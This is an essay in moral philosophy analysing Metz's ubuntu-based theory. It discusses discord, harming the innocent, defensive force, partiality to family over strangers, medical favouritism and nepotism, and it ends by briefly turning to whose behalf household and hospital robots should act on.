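Wiredu can use sympathetic impartiality to reject a bad custom, no matter how close the people who follow it are. It is less obvious how Metz can reject a bad relationship. We usually value capacities because of what people can do with them, but Metz values the capacity to relate communally for its own sake and derives our reasons to use it from that value. Woodard asks why the value of the capacity should give us reasons for some uses and not for others.

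People could use their capacity to identify with others and show solidarity to maintain a toxic relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. Woodard assumes that Metz does not want to recommend this. But if Metz's explanation is that toxic relationships are bad, he seems to be relying on the value of relationships, when he had meant to start from the value of the capacity. Kant could appeal to the categorical imperative to exclude malign ends, and Woodard asks whether anything in Metz's theory can also exclude them.

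A communal relationship is defined partly by solidarity, so years without it don't make two people closer. If a father has bullied his son for thirty years and rarely shown him any solidarity, most of those years add nothing to their closeness. The father may have been kind when his son was small, and that may still count for something. But the son also has a duty to himself to leave an abusive relationship, which could outweigh what he still owes his father.

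Metz similarly argues that if your spouse can no longer be happy with you, a good marriage is no longer possible, so you no longer have a reason of relationship to stay. He denies that only happiness matters, since almost everyone would prefer a marriage in which the spouses go out of their way to please each other to one in which they are equally happy because they take pills. This is a sensible account of why marriages should sometimes end, but it depends on whether a good relationship is still possible, which is the kind of consideration Woodard thinks Metz needs to avoid.

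The definition does not exclude a loyal gang so easily. Suppose the members rob shops, but they grew up together, think of themselves as a "we", and look after each other's children when one of them is in prison. Metz could say that they lack full solidarity, which includes helping one another become better people. But this would only make them somewhat less close, since plenty of ordinary friends are close without doing much to improve each other's characters.

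Closeness probably strengthens some duties within the gang. If one member is bleeding, another has more reason than a stranger to drive him to hospital. It is much less plausible that closeness gives a member reason to keep watch while the others rob a shop. Metz could explain the difference without judging how good the gang's relationships are. The shopkeeper is also capable of relating communally, and robbing him does not respect that capacity. One could therefore say that people may exercise this capacity only in ways that respect everyone who has it, including themselves. This rule would play much the same role as the categorical imperative does for Kant.

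This condition would exclude some uses of the capacity, but it would not explain why we have reason to pursue the rest. A Kantian, for example, has reason to help the coin collector without having any reason to take up coin collecting. Metz thinks we have reason both to form communal relationships and to support existing ones, so he still needs to answer Woodard about why we should form them. The missing explanation matters less for closeness, since the relationships that make people close already exist.

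It seems better to say that closeness gives the gang member no reason to keep watch than that it gives him a weak reason, which the shopkeeper's claim outweighs. Metz describes two similar options for a person who is attacking you. Perhaps there is always some reason to help him, which self-defence can outweigh, or perhaps there is a reason only if he is innocent. When a reason is outweighed, you can still owe something because of it, such as an apology to a friend for missing lunch. If the gang member had an outweighed reason to help with the robbery, he might owe his friends an apology for staying at home, which seems absurd.

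## When discordant acts are wrong and when they are justified

In *An African Theory of Just Causes for War*, Metz calls acts that oppose communal relating, such as robbing a shopkeeper, discordant. He defines discord by four features: distance instead of togetherness, subordination instead of coordination, harm instead of aid, and cruelty instead of altruism. The first two constitute division and the last two ill will. A foreman in charge of migrant workers might show all four.

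| Part of communal relating | Its opposite | What the foreman does |
|---|---|---|
| enjoying a sense of togetherness | treating others as separate and inferior | tells the workers that people like them don't belong in the canteen |
| coordinating with others | subordinating them or undermining their ends | locks up their passports so that they can't leave |
| acting for their good | harming them | houses them beside leaking chemicals |
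| sympathy and altruism | cruelty or selfishness | does all this to save money and enjoys their fear |

Slavery, torture and apartheid are discordant in all four ways, but some acts are discordant in just one. If a state required every embryo to be genetically enhanced, the children might benefit, but Metz calls such a policy "discordantly uncooperative" towards the parents because it would give them no say.

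In the war chapter, Metz says that isolation and indifference are often wrong, but that subordination and harm are worse. He is less consistent about whether indifference counts as discord. In *Human Dignity, Capital Punishment, and an African Moral Theory*, Metz (2010) counted being unconcerned about someone's well-being as discord, and even failing to act for their good. The definition in his 2025 reply to critics is narrower, covering subordination, harm and "action expressing indifference to others' good".

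The word "action" helps distinguish discord from a mere failure to help. A driver who passes a stranded motorist fails to help him, while one who siphons his petrol harms him. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river without asking who drinks from it shows indifference through an action.

Failing to help can also be wrong. Metz (2014) lists "refusing ever to help" alongside lying and stealing. Even so, Metz suggests in the 2025 reply that a hermit who refuses to share himself with others may have a right to do wrong, so that people would violate a duty by forcing him to join in.

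### What one may not do to innocent people

Metz's restriction applies to very unfriendly treatment of innocent people. In the war chapter, a person is innocent if she has not been substantially discordant and is not responsible for others being so. Metz thinks subordinating or harming her severely denigrates her capacity to relate communally, whatever good comes of it.

In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A mob is angry about an apparent crime and will beat and kill two innocent people unless the sheriff frames, flogs and executes one innocent man. A utilitarian might answer that framing him would do more harm in the long run, because the real criminal would go free and people would stop trusting the courts. So Metz adds that there was no crime, that the sheriff can't convince the mob of this in time, and that nobody will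 ever find out about the framing. He thinks the sheriff should still refuse.

Metz bases this verdict on human dignity in general, without choosing between accounts of it. The relational account also seems to support it, since the sheriff would be subordinating and harming a man who had done nothing of the kind to anyone. But two people will die if he refuses. If letting them die were as discordant as killing, both options would violate the restriction, and the sheriff might as well save the larger number. The verdict therefore depends on distinguishing discord from failing to help. The sheriff can still try to protect the two people, for example by barring the jail door and pleading with the mob, as long as he doesn't kill someone else to save them.

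In Metz's second case, a self-driving car is carrying two critically injured passengers who will die unless they reach a hospital in time. The car can get them there only by running down a pedestrian. Metz thinks the designers should not program it to do so. His reason is that respect for dignity forbids treating people merely as a means to the greater good. This doesn't quite fit the case, because the pedestrian's presence doesn't help the passengers, who would have been better off with an empty road. A restriction on severe discord fits better, since running her down severely harms her whether or not anyone is using her.

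Edwin Etieyibo, a specialist in African philosophy, thinks the priority Metz gives to existing relationships could excuse harming outsiders. Suppose a firm sells cigarettes only to distant customers, and the substantial revenue goes to the firm and its own community. Metz replies that the firm would be exploiting people's addiction in order to sell them something likely to make them seriously ill or kill them. In his view, this is unfriendly treatment of innocent people, and the firm may not sacrifice their urgent interests for the trivial interests of wealthy shareholders, however close its ties to those shareholders.

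Metz's reply is easiest to accept when the money goes to people who hardly need it. If it paid for a lifesaving clinic in the firm's home town, the interests on both sides would be urgent. Metz doesn't discuss this version, but the restriction should still apply, as it did in the hospital case, where the passengers' lives were at stake. The firm's ties to the town may give it a stronger reason to fund a clinic, but they don't make it acceptable to raise the money by selling cigarettes to strangers.

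A customer who knows the risks and isn't yet addicted is a harder case. Metz's argument relies on addiction, so it counts more clearly against selling to habitual smokers than against selling someone a first packet, although the firm presumably hopes the first packet will lead to others.

### Force against an aggressor

The restriction protects innocent people, and Metz makes an exception for those who have been discordant themselves. He thinks that respect for people's capacity to relate communally sometimes permits acting discordantly in order to prevent, correct or punish "an initial and greater" discord. In his main example, a peacekeeper comes upon aggressors trying to kill a woman merely because of her ethnicity. The woman may fight back, and the peacekeeper may shoot the aggressors if that is necessary to protect her.

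The aggressors can also relate communally, so Metz has to explain why shooting them doesn't degrade this capacity. In the war chapter, he compares the case to a Kantian who approves of locking up a kidnapper because it restricts one person's wrongful use of his autonomy to protect another's autonomy. Metz similarly thinks discord need not degrade anyone's capacity for harmony if it is the only way to stop someone from disrespecting that capacity in another person. Protecting the victim also shows respect for her, and he thinks anyone who can do so with little sacrifice seems to have a duty to.

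In 2010, Metz criticised the South African Constitutional Court's reasons for rejecting the death penalty. He agreed with the court's conclusion, but argued that all eight reasons he found in its judgment would also rule out killing aggressors to defend others. For example, one justice said that ubuntu requires us to value another person's life at least as much as our own, which executioners seem not to do. Metz replied that if intentional killing always showed this kind of disrespect, a peacekeeper who killed people to stop ethnic cleansing would show it too.

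The war chapter permits defensive force only if it is likely to work, uses the least discord necessary, and responds to comparable discord by the person it is used against. A peacekeeper is therefore not permitted to kill attackers if a warning shot could drive them away. Force can serve to incapacitate, deter or reform an aggressor, or to make him compensate his victims.

Metz treats these conditions as sufficient but not necessary, because he thinks severe punishment can also be permissible when it isn't needed for defence. He wants punishment to do good through labour that compensates victims and reforms offenders. An executed prisoner cannot do this labour, which may help explain why Metz would let the peacekeeper shoot but would not let the state hang the same attackers after their arrest. He also rules out going to war to punish aggressors for retribution or to deter others.

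### What "greater" measures and who started it

Metz states the exception in slightly different ways. In 2014 and in the war chapter, the initial discord has to be comparable to the response, but in 2025 it has to be greater than the response. The difference matters if one man is about to kill one woman and a peacekeeper can stop him only by killing him. His death would be as great a harm as hers, so a strict reading of "greater" might forbid the killing, though Metz surely means to allow it.

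One could keep the word "greater" by measuring all four parts of discord. The attacker despises the woman, but the peacekeeper need not despise him, so the attack is more discordant even if the physical harm is equal. But then a peacekeeper who hated the attacker might act wrongly by firing the same shot. It might also be harder to justify stopping an attacker who killed for pay, without hatred. It seems better to require only comparable discord and to measure it mainly by subordination and harm, as Metz does when he restates the rule in the war chapter.

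Another question is whether to add up the harm to all the aggressors. Metz imagines that the only way to save an innocent woman from three men seeking to abuse her is to wound all three gravely. He thinks one should wound them, even if the world would have somewhat less harmony overall, counting the effects on the men's families. He doesn't explain how to compare the harms, but his verdict suggests comparing what one does to each man with what that man was trying to do. If the harms to the aggressors were added up, a victim would lose her protection when enough people attacked her.

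Metz counts someone as having started a conflict if he threatens to subordinate or harm others, or authorises someone else to do so. The woman therefore doesn't have to wait until she is hit before defending herself, and a politician who orders her killing from his office is also an aggressor.

But someone who starts a quarrel can still be justified in a later unfriendly act. Suppose a man shoves another in a bar, and the other pulls a knife. A stabbing is far worse than a shove, so the first man may defend himself. In his reply to critics, Metz speaks of responding to an "initial (or otherwise wrongful) unfriendliness", which could cover this case.

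Long feuds are harder to judge. If two families have been killing each other for generations, nobody may know who started it. Whether a raid was a justified response depends on whether the previous raid was wrongful, which depends on the one before it. Metz doesn't discuss feuds, but his definition of innocence suggests looking at what each person has done instead of at the family's history. A cousin who has never raided anyone or supported a raid is innocent, even if his grandfather started the feud.

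### Anger and forgiveness

Some philosophers who write about ubuntu think a relational ethic cannot allow this exception. According to Metz, Bernard Matolino objected in 2025 that such an ethic can never prescribe anti-social acts, only peaceful responses such as preventing conflict, rehabilitating offenders and encouraging forgiveness. Mechthild Nagel had accepted this result in 2023. On this view, the peacekeeper could presumably reason with the attackers or stand in their way, but not shoot them.

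Metz replies that his principle requires respecting the capacity to relate communally, not relating communally on every occasion, and the woman has that capacity too. This answers Matolino well because it shows how force can be compatible with the principle. Against Nagel, it shows only that the result is hard to accept when peaceful methods will not save the woman, not that Nagel is inconsistent.

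In *Disruptive Emotions and Affective Injustice Within an African-Inspired Relational Ethics*, Carman (2024) describes another reason to be wary of calls for harmony. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, complained that people constantly reminded Africans how peace-loving they were, as though revolution would be immoral for them. Carman also cites Colin Chasi's argument that violence can help bring about a more just society, as in the struggle against apartheid. Chasi's argument justifies violence by its results, whereas Metz is willing to protect the woman even at some cost to overall harmony.

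Carman argued in 2023 that Metz's theory could permit anger as well as force. Tutu listed anger and resentment among the things that corrode harmony. Carman worried that victims of apartheid would then have to choose between being rightly angry and acting morally. She describes this as affective injustice, a wrong done to people as beings with emotions. She argued that, on Metz's theory, anger at someone who has misused his capacity for harmonious relationships can be a way of respecting that capacity and part of showing solidarity with his victims.

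Metz agrees that such anger can be appropriate, but thinks it has more to do with virtue than with right action. A peacekeeper who shoots the attackers acts permissibly even without feeling anything, but may be a better person for being angry with them. This distinction works for feelings, but people also express their anger by shouting, refusing to shake hands or breaking off contact. These are mildly discordant acts, so presumably the exception allows them in response to a comparable or greater wrong.

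Carman also asked about structural injustice, where no particular person seems guilty. Metz accepts her suggestion that institutions are something like agents and can treat people disrespectfully through their policies. This helps explain why a victim might be angry with a housing department, but not whom the victim may act against, since the clerk at the counter may have done nothing wrong.

In the 2024 article, Carman concluded that her earlier defence of Metz had failed. The theory can accommodate anger only because it gives basic value to an individual's capacity for harmony instead of to harmony itself. She now doubts that this capacity is relational, because a person living alone can have it and might even exercise it by being friendly towards herself. Carman therefore thinks the theory loses the priority that African communitarianism characteristically gives to harmonious community.

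Her objection is to how communitarian the theory is, so even if she is right, it doesn't show that the peacekeeper or the angry victim acts wrongly. But if she is right, many communitarians would reject the feature Metz relies on to answer Matolino.

### Harmony and individual freedom

Oyowe (2013) had made a similar objection about freedom. He imagines a gay man in a community that deeply disapproves of homosexuality and sees it as a threat to its harmony. If the man's freedom matters more than harmony, Oyowe argues, Metz's theory is really a liberal one. If harmony matters more, the theory can't protect the man's rights. And if the two matter equally, people can't decide between them without appealing to a further value.

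Metz replied that he was relying on one basic value rather than balancing two. That value is the dignity people have because of their capacity for communal relationships, and respecting that capacity includes leaving them free from interference. Locking a man in a small cage for decades because he has gay sex would be very unfriendly and would stunt his own capacity to be friendly. On this view, the community's disapproval isn't a rival good that might outweigh his freedom.

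The 2022 principle makes this structure explicit, so it avoids Oyowe's objection in its original form. The gay man's neighbours might claim that he was discordant first, by setting himself apart from their way of life. Even if he was, keeping one's distance is a mild form of discord, so it couldn't justify anything as severe as prison.

Oyowe has a stronger case with one of Metz's own examples. Metz had suggested that locking up an innocent person who carries a virulent disease, in order to protect others, might not degrade that person's dignity. Oyowe sees this as harmony taking priority over freedom. The carrier has not been discordant, so the exception for aggressors doesn't apply to him. Metz doesn't discuss the case in his 2014 reply.

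Quarantine can be much less discordant than prison if the authorities explain it to the carrier, look after him and release him as soon as they can. One might also justify it by other people's rights, as Oyowe would, since he thinks only a stronger right can justify limiting a right. But the injured passengers in the self-driving car had a right to life too, and this didn't justify running down the pedestrian. A better explanation may be that the carrier is the source of the danger, even though it isn't his fault, while the pedestrian is merely in the way. Metz would have to add this distinction to his account of innocence. The difficulty gives some support to *Humanness and Harmony* (Allais 2022), which questions whether a theory based on ubuntu as a single value can ground human rights.

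According to Carman, Oyowe has since criticised the 2022 theory for not being genuinely relational. This criticism is close to the first part of Oyowe's earlier objection, that Metz can secure individual freedom only by giving up what made the theory communitarian.

### Harming an intimate and having no harmless option

Metz's theory suggests that it is worse to harm someone close to you than to do the same thing to a stranger, though he doesn't say so himself. He thinks people have more reason to continue a relationship the longer and stronger it is. If a woman steals from her sister, she wrongs her in the same way that she would wrong a stranger, and she also acts against the added reason she has to continue their relationship.

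This doesn't make the stranger less protected, because he has the same moral status as the sister. So even if it would be worse for a woman to break her mother's arm than a stranger's, it doesn't follow that she may break a stranger's arm to stop someone else from breaking her mother's.

*Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* gives closeness a larger role in justifying harm. The paper argues that war can sometimes be justified even though soldiers can't fight one without violating people's rights. Part of the reason is that soldiers have duties to protect their families, friends and comrades, which they can sometimes fulfil only by killing. On Metz's theory, an aggressor is liable to force because of what he has done, so the peacekeeper may shoot whether the woman is his sister or a stranger. If he could save his sister only by shooting an innocent bystander, the restriction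 would normally forbid it.

Sometimes every option involves harming an innocent person. In Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz considers a self-driving car that will hit two pedestrians if it continues forward and one if it swerves. He thinks it appears right for the car to hit the one. He doesn't explain how this fits with his verdict on the hospital run, but a natural explanation is that on the way to the hospital, the car can slow down and hit nobody, even though its passengers will then die. When the car can only continue or swerve, it will hit an innocent person however its designers have programmed it, so they should program it to harm as few as possible.

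Metz states no general rule for such cases. A rule of choosing the least discordant option would fit his requirement to use the least force necessary, and it would be easy to apply when the options differ only in how many people get hurt. If a woman's brakes fail and she has to hit either her cousin or a stranger, her tie to her cousin presumably gives her reason to spare him. If she has to hit either her cousin or two strangers, the right choice depends on whether that tie can count for as much as a second victim, which Metz doesn't address in his discussion of discord.

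## Family against stranger

Most choices between a relative and a stranger don't involve injuring anyone. A woman might have a spare seat in her car, a free afternoon or a little money that either of them could use. The one she turns down misses a benefit, but she hasn't acted discordantly towards him. The restriction on harming innocent people therefore doesn't apply, and she has to weigh closeness against need.

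### When both lives are at stake

In the original rescue case, the mother's and the stranger's needs are about equal. In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz writes that on a characteristic African view "one would do wrong not to save one's mother", so the daughter is required, not just permitted, to save her. He contrasts this with utilitarianism, under which she should toss a coin if both rescues would do equal good, and save the stranger if that would do even slightly more.

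A utilitarian might answer that Metz has left out some of the consequences. Losing her mother would devastate the daughter, and parents would feel less secure if their children would toss a coin to decide whether to save them. But the stranger presumably has a family too, and if his is larger, counting the mourners could favour saving him. Metz thinks the daughter shouldn't have to count mourners at all.

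For this argument to work, closeness must sometimes outweigh a larger benefit to the stranger. If the mother is seventy-five and the stranger twenty-five, saving him would probably preserve many more years of life. If closeness mattered only when the benefits were equal, the daughter would have to save the stranger, just as a utilitarian would. Metz thinks she should save her mother even if the stranger would gain somewhat more, but he doesn't say how much more would change his answer.

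The mother might also beg her daughter to save the young man. Metz thinks people may sacrifice their own good for others even when this lowers total welfare. For example, a hungry mother may give her son food that would do her more good than him. By the same reasoning, the mother could presumably give up her own rescue. Since the daughter owes the extra duty to her mother, her mother can probably release her from it, which would leave the mother and the young man with equal claims. Still, few people would blame the daughter for ignoring the request.

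### Shoes for a son, a tool for a stranger

Etieyibo thinks need should decide whom we help. In a case Metz quotes in his 2025 reply, a parent can either give a stranger in another country a textbook or a farming tool needed for subsistence, or give his own son a toy or new shoes. Etieyibo judges the stranger's need more important and pressing, which suggests the parent should help the stranger. On this view, the son can still come first when his need is greater, but never just because he is the parent's son.

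Metz replies that much depends on details, such as whether the boy already has enough toys, and whether his old shoes are worn through or so scruffy that people notice them at social functions. He thinks anyone who finds these details relevant already accepts that need isn't the only thing that matters. He concludes that a person can have "sufficient moral reason" to meet an intimate's moderate interests before a stranger's urgent ones, though he doesn't extend this to an intimate's trivial interests.

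The argument doesn't work as it stands. Whether the boy's shoes have holes affects how much he needs new ones, so Etieyibo would ask about it too. To show that closeness matters, one has to keep the needs the same and change the relationship. For example, the father might have to choose between buying shoes for his son, identical shoes for an unknown boy across town, or the farming tool. Many people would let him buy the shoes for his son, but would find it strange if he bought them for the unknown boy while a farmer went without the tool. The two boys need shoes equally, so the difference must come from the father's relationship with his son.

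This comparison supports Metz's conclusion better than his own questions do, but not for every pair of shoes. If the farmer's family will go hungry without the tool, avoiding some embarrassment at a wedding seems a poor reason to leave them without it. Metz says only that one "can" have sufficient reason, so he may agree. Either avoiding mild embarrassment is too minor to count as a moderate interest, or he gives parents a great deal of latitude.

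How often the father makes this choice also matters. His son will outgrow the shoes within a year, and if the father is allowed to put new shoes first every time, he might never help a farmer. Metz thinks we have impartial duties to strangers, so presumably the father has to help them eventually. Whether he may buy this year's shoes then depends partly on what he has given in the past, which can't be judged from closeness or need.

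### Nine combinations of interests

Metz distinguishes trivial, moderate and urgent interests but does not define the boundaries between them. One more toy is a trivial interest for a child who has plenty, decent shoes are a moderate one, and food or survival is urgent. The table below assumes that the agent can help either one intimate, such as a close relative, or one stranger. "Settled" marks verdicts that Metz gives, and "inferable" marks those that follow fairly directly from what he says.

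| | Stranger's interest is trivial | Stranger's interest is moderate | Stranger's interest is urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intimate's interest is trivial** | Inferable: intimate first, though probably not as a duty | Open | Settled: stranger first |
| **Intimate's interest is moderate** | Inferable: intimate first | Inferable: intimate first | Partly settled: the agent may sometimes put the intimate first; open whether he must |
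| **Intimate's interest is urgent** | Inferable: intimate first | Inferable: intimate first | Settled: intimate first, as a duty |

Only the easy verdicts can be inferred. When an intimate needs help at least as much as a stranger does, need gives no reason to prefer the stranger, and closeness gives an extra reason to help the intimate. Favouring the intimate is not quite a duty, though, when both interests are trivial. A host who offers the last biscuit to a visitor instead of her daughter does nothing wrong, and Metz cites the traditional welcome for visitors in African villages as a sign that everyone matters morally.

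A 2011 article by Metz and the political theorist Daniel Bell, quoted in Msibi's *Ubuntu and Corruption* (2019), further supports putting a stranger's urgent interests before an intimate's trivial ones. Metz and Bell recognise a duty to help strangers in car accidents even if it makes us late home for dinner. Metz similarly limits the priority of human beings over animals. He thinks it would be wrong to sacrifice a person's urgent interests for an animal's, but also wrong to sacrifice an animal's urgent interests for a person's trivial ones, as in hunting for sport.

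Whether to give one's son a toy or an unknown boy decent shoes remains an open question. Metz's remark about trivial interests applies only when the stranger's interests are urgent, so it doesn't settle this case.

Metz also varies between describing a duty and a permission. In the introduction to his 2022 book, he writes that an agent "is obligated to do more" for people related to her in certain ways. In his 2009 chapter *African Moral Theory and Public Governance*, he says that one "may and should" save one's child before a stranger, and soon afterwards that it would be "acceptable" to save a loved one first.

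The difference matters most when an intimate's moderate interests conflict with a stranger's urgent ones. Philosophers often call a reason sufficient if it makes an act permissible, and decisive if it makes the act a duty. If Metz means "sufficient" in this sense, the father may either buy the shoes or send the tool. This seems the better reading, because a father surely doesn't wrong his son by letting him wear scruffy shoes so that a family can farm.

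However, such a permission is hard to fit into the rest of Metz's theory. He says that his view, like much of the African tradition, is suspicious of the idea that some good acts go beyond duty. If the father must always do what he has most moral reason to do, he has a choice only when his reasons are evenly balanced or impossible to compare. Metz would have to explain why the father has a choice in other cases.

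### Weak ties, large numbers and doubtful needs

Many people are neither intimates nor strangers. In another passage that Msibi quotes, Bell and Metz write that our duties to help "diminish in intensity the farther we go from" personal relationships. Metz's example of a weaker tie is between a doctor and a long-term patient. Metz thinks it would be wrong for the doctor to disregard this patient's needs whenever another doctor's patient had marginally greater ones.

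So a fairly weak tie can outweigh a small difference in need, but not necessarily a large one. If a colleague wants help preparing for an interview while a stranger is searching the park for a missing child, one should help the stranger. But one might stay at home if the person with the interview were one's own nervous daughter and plenty of others had joined the search.

The number of strangers can matter too. Metz thought it right for a self-driving car to hit one pedestrian instead of two, so he lets numbers count when the people are equally distant. But he doesn't say how many strangers it would take to outweigh one's mother.

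Invented numbers can illustrate how much this depends on the way closeness and need combine. Suppose a trivial interest scores 1, a moderate interest 10 and an urgent interest 40. Closeness could multiply an intimate's score or add a fixed amount to it.

| Effect of closeness | Son's moderate interest against a stranger's urgent one | Son's trivial interest against a stranger's urgent one | Son's trivial interest against a stranger's moderate one | Strangers needed to outweigh a mother's life |
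|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 5 | Son (50 to 40) | Stranger (40 to 5) | Stranger (10 to 5) | 6 |
| Multiply by 15 | Son (150 to 40) | Stranger (40 to 15) | Son (15 to 10) | 16 |
| Add 35 | Son (45 to 40) | Stranger (40 to 36) | Son (36 to 10) | 2 |

All three methods fit what Metz says about a stranger's urgent interests. But they give different results for the toy and the unknown boy's shoes, and two strangers outweigh the mother on one method while it takes sixteen on another. Adding a fixed amount seems the least plausible, because it gives the father nearly as strong a reason to buy his son a toy as to buy him shoes he needs. But multiplying by 15 would require the daughter to let fourteen strangers die to save her mother, which even many people who believe in putting family first would reject.

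The calculation assumes that strangers' claims can be added together. Someone who thinks respect is always owed to individuals might deny this, but would then struggle to explain why the car should hit one pedestrian rather than two.

We also often know much less about strangers' needs. The father can see his son's shoes, but he knows about the farmer only from a charity's leaflet. If there is a fifty per cent chance that the tool will never arrive, its expected value falls from 40 to 20. This uncertainty gives even an impartial person some reason to help people nearby, so it isn't evidence that closeness matters in itself.

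Familiarity can also mislead us. The father hears about the scruffy shoes every morning and never hears from the farmer. In his 2009 chapter, Metz warns that officials who are allowed to favour their friends will tend to overrate their friends' qualifications, and he cites research that found such bias unconscious and almost unavoidable. Parents probably overrate their children's needs in the same way, so the father should be a little suspicious when he concludes that new shoes are more than a trivial interest.

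### Doctors and their patients

The philosopher Christopher Wareham challenged Metz's defence of partiality in 2017. Metz had argued that his theory best explains several intuitions in medical ethics, such as that health workers should favour the patients they are directly responsible for. Wareham replied that impartial theories can explain the plausible intuitions equally well, and added that accepting partiality in all cases would lead to unjust allocation of medical resources. He didn't think this counted against African medical ethics as such, and sketched some theories that combine impartiality with elements of African thought.

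The doctor's duty to her own patients might be explained impartially. Patients do better when each has a doctor who knows their history and takes responsibility for their care, so a hospital that cared equally about all its patients would still tell each doctor to concentrate on her own. Children likewise do better when particular adults look after them, which might explain why the father may buy shoes for his son before he buys them for a boy he doesn't know.

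To answer this, Metz needs cases in which closeness and an efficient division of labour lead to different verdicts. Suppose a doctor treated a man for twenty years, until the hospital moved him to a colleague's ward last month. This evening both he and a patient she took on yesterday would like to see her. The division of labour favours the new patient, while closeness favours the former one. Most people would probably say that she should treat the new patient first, but that she also owes her former patient a visit, which she doesn't owe to the others on his ward. Metz's theory explains the duty to visit better than the impartial theory does, but the impartial theory better explains why she should treat the new patient first.

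The rescue case is harder for the impartialist, because nobody has given the daughter the job of rescuing her mother. An impartialist could say that the world is better if people love their parents, and that those who do will save them first. This explains why we shouldn't blame the daughter for saving her mother, but it explains less well why she would do wrong to save the stranger instead. Metz's best reply to the first half of Wareham's challenge therefore depends on his claim that the daughter has a duty to save her mother. Someone who thinks she may save either of them needs his theory much less.

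The worry about medical resources depends on the form of favouritism. Blumenthal-Barby notes in *Is partiality justified?* that clinicians may order tests their own patients want or would benefit from with little concern for cost, or may put a particular patient first for a scarce resource such as an organ. If surgeons could push their own patients up the transplant list, livers would go to the people with the most determined surgeons. People without a regular doctor, who are often badly off already, would have nobody to push for them.

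Metz can reply that he doesn't accept partiality in every case. He calls long and strong ties "one factor" in deciding whom to help, and he wouldn't let a patient's trivial interests outweigh a stranger's urgent ones. He can also distinguish between help that a doctor gives with her own time and goods that she distributes on everyone's behalf. A surgeon may stay late to comfort a patient she has known for years. But to get him a liver out of turn, she would have to deceive the people who run the list and undermine the other patients' fair chance of treatment, which would make it a discordant act as well as a choice between two benefits.

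This reply is more convincing for organs than for tests. A doctor who orders an extra scan may act within her authority and deceive nobody, but if all her colleagues do the same, the hospital will run out of money. The hospital therefore needs some rules that give equal weight to every patient, including those no doctor knows well. So Wareham seems right about how to allocate scarce resources, but doctors can still favour their own patients within the rules.

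Gantsho and Wareham (2021) later defended a much more demanding duty to distant patients, arguing that health workers from high-income countries have a moral obligation to work in poorer ones. On Metz's theory, a doctor's long-standing patients would give her some reason to stay in her home country. But their tie to her is weaker than a family tie, and if a colleague could take them over, their interest in keeping her would be moderate at most. Her children would give her a better reason to stay.

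### Jobs and contracts for relatives

The distinction between one's own help and goods that belong to everyone also matters when judging nepotism. Suppose an official can award a government contract to her cousin's firm or to a stranger's slightly better firm. The cousin's interest in the contract is at least moderate, so if they are close, the principle seems to favour him. Metz accepts that an official's love for her relatives probably gives her a pro tanto reason to favour them, since government jobs and contracts would clearly benefit them. He also observes that some officials who rig tenders for their relatives believe that charity begins at home.

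Metz nevertheless thinks that nepotism is wrong. A state that routinely favoured its officials' relatives would treat most citizens as outsiders while forcing them to pay taxes for the relatives' benefit. These citizens would come to see the state as separate from them. The state can avoid this only if its officials don't favour their families, so each official has a duty to help by not favouring theirs.

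Metz argues that an official who gave her cousin a contract would be exploiting her colleagues and their relatives, who had gone without such favours, even though one contract wouldn't make the whole state nepotistic. He considers this an unfriendly way to help someone you love, and compares it to taking a stranger's liver to save a relative, which nobody may do.

The comparison is of limited help because Metz's restriction covers only very unfriendly treatment, and giving a minor job to a cousin who is almost the best candidate is far less harmful than taking someone's liver. The argument therefore relies on exploitation. It is weakest where nepotism is most common, because an official whose colleagues have nearly all hired their own relatives already isn't taking advantage of their restraint.

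A better argument would focus on the public. Taxpayers fund the job, and applicants spend time on their applications because they believe the competition is fair. An official who has already chosen her cousin deceives the applicants and uses taxpayers' money for her own ends, whatever her colleagues do. Msibi, who agrees with Metz that ubuntu forbids nepotism, similarly argues that hiring relatives without considering merit violates public trust, and that secrecy makes it worse because friendly relations require people to share and work together.

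So the ban on nepotism follows from the duty to respect everyone, together with the premise that officials control public resources on everyone's behalf. The partial duties in Metz's theory would, on their own, favour the cousin. The premise isn't unusual. According to Msibi, the philosopher John Cottingham defends partiality in private life but thinks officials should distribute public goods impartially. But the premise is an addition to the principle, and Metz says his 2022 book is about morality between persons and leaves the justice of institutions for later work.

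Metz thinks officials shouldn't use friendship even to break a tie. If two candidates are equally qualified and one is the manager's friend, he thinks the manager should choose at random or by some other impartial method. Officials who could favour their friends in a tie would start to see ties where there weren't any, and the public would suspect them of this even if they didn't. He therefore recommends much the same kind of lottery for hiring that he rejects for the mother and the stranger. These verdicts are consistent because the manager is choosing on behalf of the state, and the candidate's friendship is with the manager, not the state.

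The state can have special relationships of its own, and Metz thinks these may affect whom it hires. It may give some preference to suitably qualified veterans, out of gratitude, and to people it has seriously wronged, to make amends. An official may therefore favour a veteran she has never met over her own cousin, even if this serves the public somewhat less well.

This doesn't settle what private employers may do, since they don't spend taxes. *What Makes Nepotism Wrong?* (Mowla, 2025) defines nepotism as using one's influence within an institution to favour someone in one's social network, which leaves open whether nepotism is always wrong. Mowla cites an estimate that Americans find about half of their jobs through family, friends and other acquaintances.

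A restaurant owner who hires his daughter is spending his own money, and if customers come because it is a family restaurant, being family may even be a qualification. Metz's principle gives him a reason to hire her, and perhaps a duty if she badly needs the work. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Mowla quotes, wrote that in small family businesses nepotism "appears to be morally required".

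Mowla also describes a privately funded research fellowship in philosophy whose hiring committee considers only people with the right personal connections and overlooks other qualified applicants. Mowla suspects that the committee is acting wrongly, even though it is doubtful that anyone has a right to philosophical research of a particular quality. The wrong therefore may not be explained by the common objection that nepotism makes institutions worse at providing things to which people have a right.

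Metz's principle could explain why. The committee is giving away someone else's money, and it lets outsiders spend time on applications that it won't seriously consider, which expresses indifference to their good. But if the donor openly reserved the fellowship for her friends' children, she would be spending her own money and misleading nobody, so the principle would give little reason to object. Someone who believes in equal opportunity would still object, because a talented philosopher whose parents didn't know the donor could never get the fellowship.

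## The user of an AI system against a third party

Officials spend money on the public's behalf, so their own family ties shouldn't influence how they spend it. AI systems also act on someone's behalf, but it can be harder to say whose, because one company may design a system, another may sell it, and someone else may use it.

Metz discusses two robots in his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection. He thinks a household robot should be hospitable to visitors but should save its owner's mother before a visitor who isn't close to the family, "at least as a default". He also thinks a doctor who has programmed a hospital robot to nurse her long-term patient shouldn't let it neglect him for another doctor's patient who is slightly needier.

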